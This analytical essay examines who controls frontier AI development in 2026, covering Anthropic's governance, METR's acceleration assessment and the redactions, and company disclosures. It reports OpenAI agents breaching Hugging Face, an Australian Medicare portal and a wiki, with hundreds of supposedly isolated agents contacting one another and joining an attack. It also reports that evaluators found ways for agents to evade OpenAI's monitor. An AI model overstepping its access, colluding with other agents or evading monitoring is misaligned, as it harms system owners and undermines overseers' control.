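A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in Anthropic, which wouldn't reduce the special share's vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose the share once the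 holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The main exception is the board, because people outside Anthropic's management select most of its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven through a special share that gives it no financial stake, and the founders elect the other three through their own share. In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. The trustees choose their own successors, and the public has no vote on who they are.

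Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no general vote. The chip companies and other suppliers that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering accepted the same terms. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it helped reverse the board's decision. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, so a threat to withdraw it would matter much more than any vote.

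The trust isn't fully independent of the people it oversees. Fortune reported that before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of its investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's trustees know from the start that executives and staff could defeat them, which OpenAI's directors learned only during a crisis.

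Investors also knew about Anthropic's plans when they bought shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down unilaterally had little reason to buy the shares. The new shareholders are therefore more likely than the general public to support the kind of internal research that drives events in *AI 2027*, even though they can't vote on it.

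### Markets in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 and investors never refuse OpenBrain money. In reality, technology shares fell in autumn 2026 and OpenAI struggled to raise all the money it wanted. The scenario's historic boom comes in August 2027, so it could still happen.

The writers were wrong to assume that investors all follow the leading company. In November 2026, investors bought more Anthropic shares than the company had first planned to sell, while OpenAI struggled to raise a fifth as much. If this continued, it could change which company leads. Under the removal test, investors would then greatly affect whether OpenAI has the next strong model, but have much less effect on whether such a model exists.

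Anthropic and OpenAI also have enough cash to withstand a long period without new investment. If OpenAI used $45 billion a year, its $130 billion would last almost three years. If the amount it used doubled in 2027 and again in 2028, the money would run out around March 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a frontier company's human researchers by then. If that takes longer, investors will have more influence, because Anthropic has cash for little more than a quarter of its $900 billion in commitments.

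## The record of events: decisions made inside the companies

Even investors who can read a frontier company's accounts can't test its unreleased models or measure how fast its research is moving. In autumn 2026, METR evaluators got an unusually close look at both inside Anthropic. Their report is the strongest evidence so far that important changes in AI happen inside a company months before outsiders hear about them.

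### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR isn't sure how closely these track broader usefulness.

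The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A sceptic could still argue from the published numbers alone that very little had changed.

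METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

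A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how Anthropic's researchers work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour when the supply of chips stays the same:

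speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in labour)

Tripling algorithmic progress therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because outsiders have had trouble interpreting Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. After an earlier staff survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. The piece also asked Anthropic to say so if the company didn't think the survey meant much.

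Anthropic's unreleased models affected METR's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Public models aren't easy to assess either. METR's update two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

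Many well-informed outsiders had underestimated the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, gave three days of talks after METR's report came out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The acceleration had not been entirely secret, however. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but most forecasters reacted much less strongly to it.

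### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down, the evidence an outsider would most want when judging whether the acceleration will continue.

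Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a list of successful research methods could help its rivals speed up too. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another team might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organizations can check the interpretation against the evidence.

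METR took no payment, and it published a finding that made Anthropic's earlier public statements look too reassuring. It also disclosed some limits on its independence. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

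Under the removal test, METR counts as an actor because its work changed what Anthropic disclosed. But its position is quite different from a court's or a regulator's, because Anthropic decided whether to let the evaluators in and what they could publish.

### Who could contest Anthropic's threshold

In its safety policy, Anthropic defines a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and the company itself decides whether that threshold has been met. According to Cotra's summary, it is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI rather than to more computing power.

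In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that the true figure could be 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

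In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed too.

That week, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in a further amendment that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision reflected Anthropic's general pace and the models it expected to build, not the performance of its current ones. On November 9, the company had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that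 both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision, though Anthropic might have reached it anyway. Anthropic had to keep its prospectus accurate, because investors can sue over materially false statements in it. California can act against misleading statements about catastrophic risk under SB 53. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and could in principle have demanded an earlier decision. None of these bodies could have declared in August that the threshold had been met. A lawsuit over a misleading statement would also be hard to win when the company's honest central estimate was between 1.9 and the threshold of 2.

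Anthropic also had reasons to favor either answer. Meeting the threshold is a safety warning, but the announcement could also look like good news to investors. Anthropic was nine days away from selling them shares and had told them that its business depended on using AI to improve AI. An outside judge would therefore be useful even if Anthropic's staff were entirely honest.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

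Google DeepMind reached almost the opposite conclusion about its own research in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

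Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps scientists design and train its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

The statements don't strictly contradict each other. A company can release models more often without the models improving faster, and AI can contribute a lot to research whose pace still depends on scarce chips. Things may also have changed in six weeks. But the report was a safety document, where a finding of no acceleration is reassuring, while an executive in an interview has good reason to describe the company as a leader in its field.

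Whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind are progressing at different speeds matters a great deal for the company-centred view. If they started level and Anthropic moved at twice the old pace for a year while Google DeepMind stayed at the old one, Anthropic would end up ahead by a year of ordinary progress, as that view predicts. If the companies merely measure acceleration differently, the race may be as close as before. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have had an outside assessment like METR's, so the public has to compare Anthropic's partly checked figure with Google DeepMind's own account.

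### Models that employees think unsafe to release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

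This is the closest real parallel to January 2027 in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 for safety reasons but uses it for research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In these responses, neither company committed to stop using a particular model, and slower releases would not reduce the risks of using one internally.

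Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that such models exist than of what a typical employee thinks about them. Still, the scenario predicted that the public would know nothing at this stage. Because some employees talked, newspaper readers learned roughly what the companies had, though not what the models could do.

### When outsiders learned about two incidents

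In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in became a public scandal that summer. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

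| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an old German-language wiki | By late May 2026 | Early September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September, when the Australian government heard |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | That summer; Hugging Face made it public, and METR published an investigation in August |
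| Anthropic privately estimates its acceleration at just under two | August | November, through METR |

Moody (2026) describes the wiki incident in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* and writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before disclosing it. There are too few cases to calculate a typical delay reliably, but the fastest disclosure came from a victim with the technical skill to investigate and no reason to keep quiet. A government department or the owner of an old website may not notice an intrusion, and then depends on the AI company to report it.

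A three-month delay would have mattered more if progress had been faster, because at twice the old pace it would cover six months of ordinary progress. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, so a government told three months late would first hear of it in December, two months after the vote on whether to keep using it.

The incidents also weaken part of the company-centred view, because they cast doubt on how much insiders know. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders chose to run the evaluation, and that decision passes the removal test, but they presumably did not choose what the agents did next. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because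 this treats software as a person and hides other important issues. One of those issues is surely who set up the test and who was supposed to be watching it.

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used up to July 21 to monitor its internal agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from reward. By October it was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. OpenAI says it has also fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. If the test prompted these changes, two outside organisations changed how a frontier company handles unreleased models, which no court had done by early December.

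### Insiders who want outsiders to decide

Some people inside the companies don't want to make the decisions that the scenarios assign to them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers signed a letter asking for outsiders to decide. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a letter can reverse a decision within days, but nearly all of them had signed it and they had jobs available elsewhere. A letter from people across the industry puts less pressure on any one chief executive, but it is more useful to legislators, who can no longer assume that everyone who understands the technology opposes intervention.

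Company leaders have also proposed ways to slow or restrict AI development. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict the most capable projects, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. They also suggested that governments or companies could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors.

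On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will accept evaluators working inside it whatever its rivals do, but wants any slowdown to apply to everyone. There is a good argument for a shared slowdown. In February the AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. If the leader paused alone for three months, a rival would catch up within two, so the pause would delay the frontier by two months at most and the leader would lose its position.

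A conditional offer is also easy to make, because the company doesn't have to do anything until somebody else meets the condition. The offer to host evaluators is more convincing evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic has already hosted METR, which caused it some embarrassment.

Computing power would be the easiest thing for an international body to measure, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Inspectors who looked only for larger training runs would have missed them. They would have to test the models or look at the research, which would require the companies' cooperation or the legal power to insist on it.

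These appeals are hard to reconcile with a story in which insiders decide everything. Executives who say that competition prevents them from slowing down are saying that they have little influence over the industry. Each can choose what happens to one company's model, but believes the industry will take the same next step either way. They could be wrong, or making excuses.

### What follows for policy

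If a few hundred people know the most important facts about AI, one response is to make it easier for them to tell others. Whistleblower protection does this by making it illegal to punish employees who report a danger. California's SB 53 already protects some staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks. A wider law could also cover engineers and contractors, and let them take confidential evidence to an official cleared to see it.

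The chance that someone reports a dangerous model depends on how many people know about the danger. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, as with Agent-2, the chance of at least one report is about 98 percent. If only the ten alignment researchers understand the danger, it falls to about 18 percent. A company can therefore weaken this protection without breaking the law by telling fewer people, and it may do so for the good reason that it fears Chinese spies. Automation has the same effect, because when AIs do the research, fewer employees are in a position to notice anything.

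Companies could also be required to disclose their internal models, including what each can do and how much it speeds up research. Giving sensitive figures only to auditors and a few officials would answer Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals, though voters and journalists would still have to trust the people who had seen them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Without a subpoena, Anthropic can withhold this evidence, and Congress knows what to ask for only because METR disclosed that the evidence existed.

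The main objection to all of these measures is that they still leave the public dependent on insiders. Employees choose whether to speak, and companies design the tests and surveys that they disclose. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR also thought that the survey had too few participants and that the report's evidence didn't justify its conclusion that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how heavily the report relied on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

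METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence. Opus 4.6 was on sale, so METR had run its own evaluations, and no user had publicly reported that the model could automate a major field of research. Outsiders can't check a model in these ways if it never leaves the company. This is a strong argument for the AI Futures Project's proposed limit on the gap between the models companies use and those available to everyone else. The limit would reduce the public's dependence on insiders more than any reporting duty would, but it would also mean releasing models sooner, and the employees who spoke to Axios think some of those models aren't safe to release.
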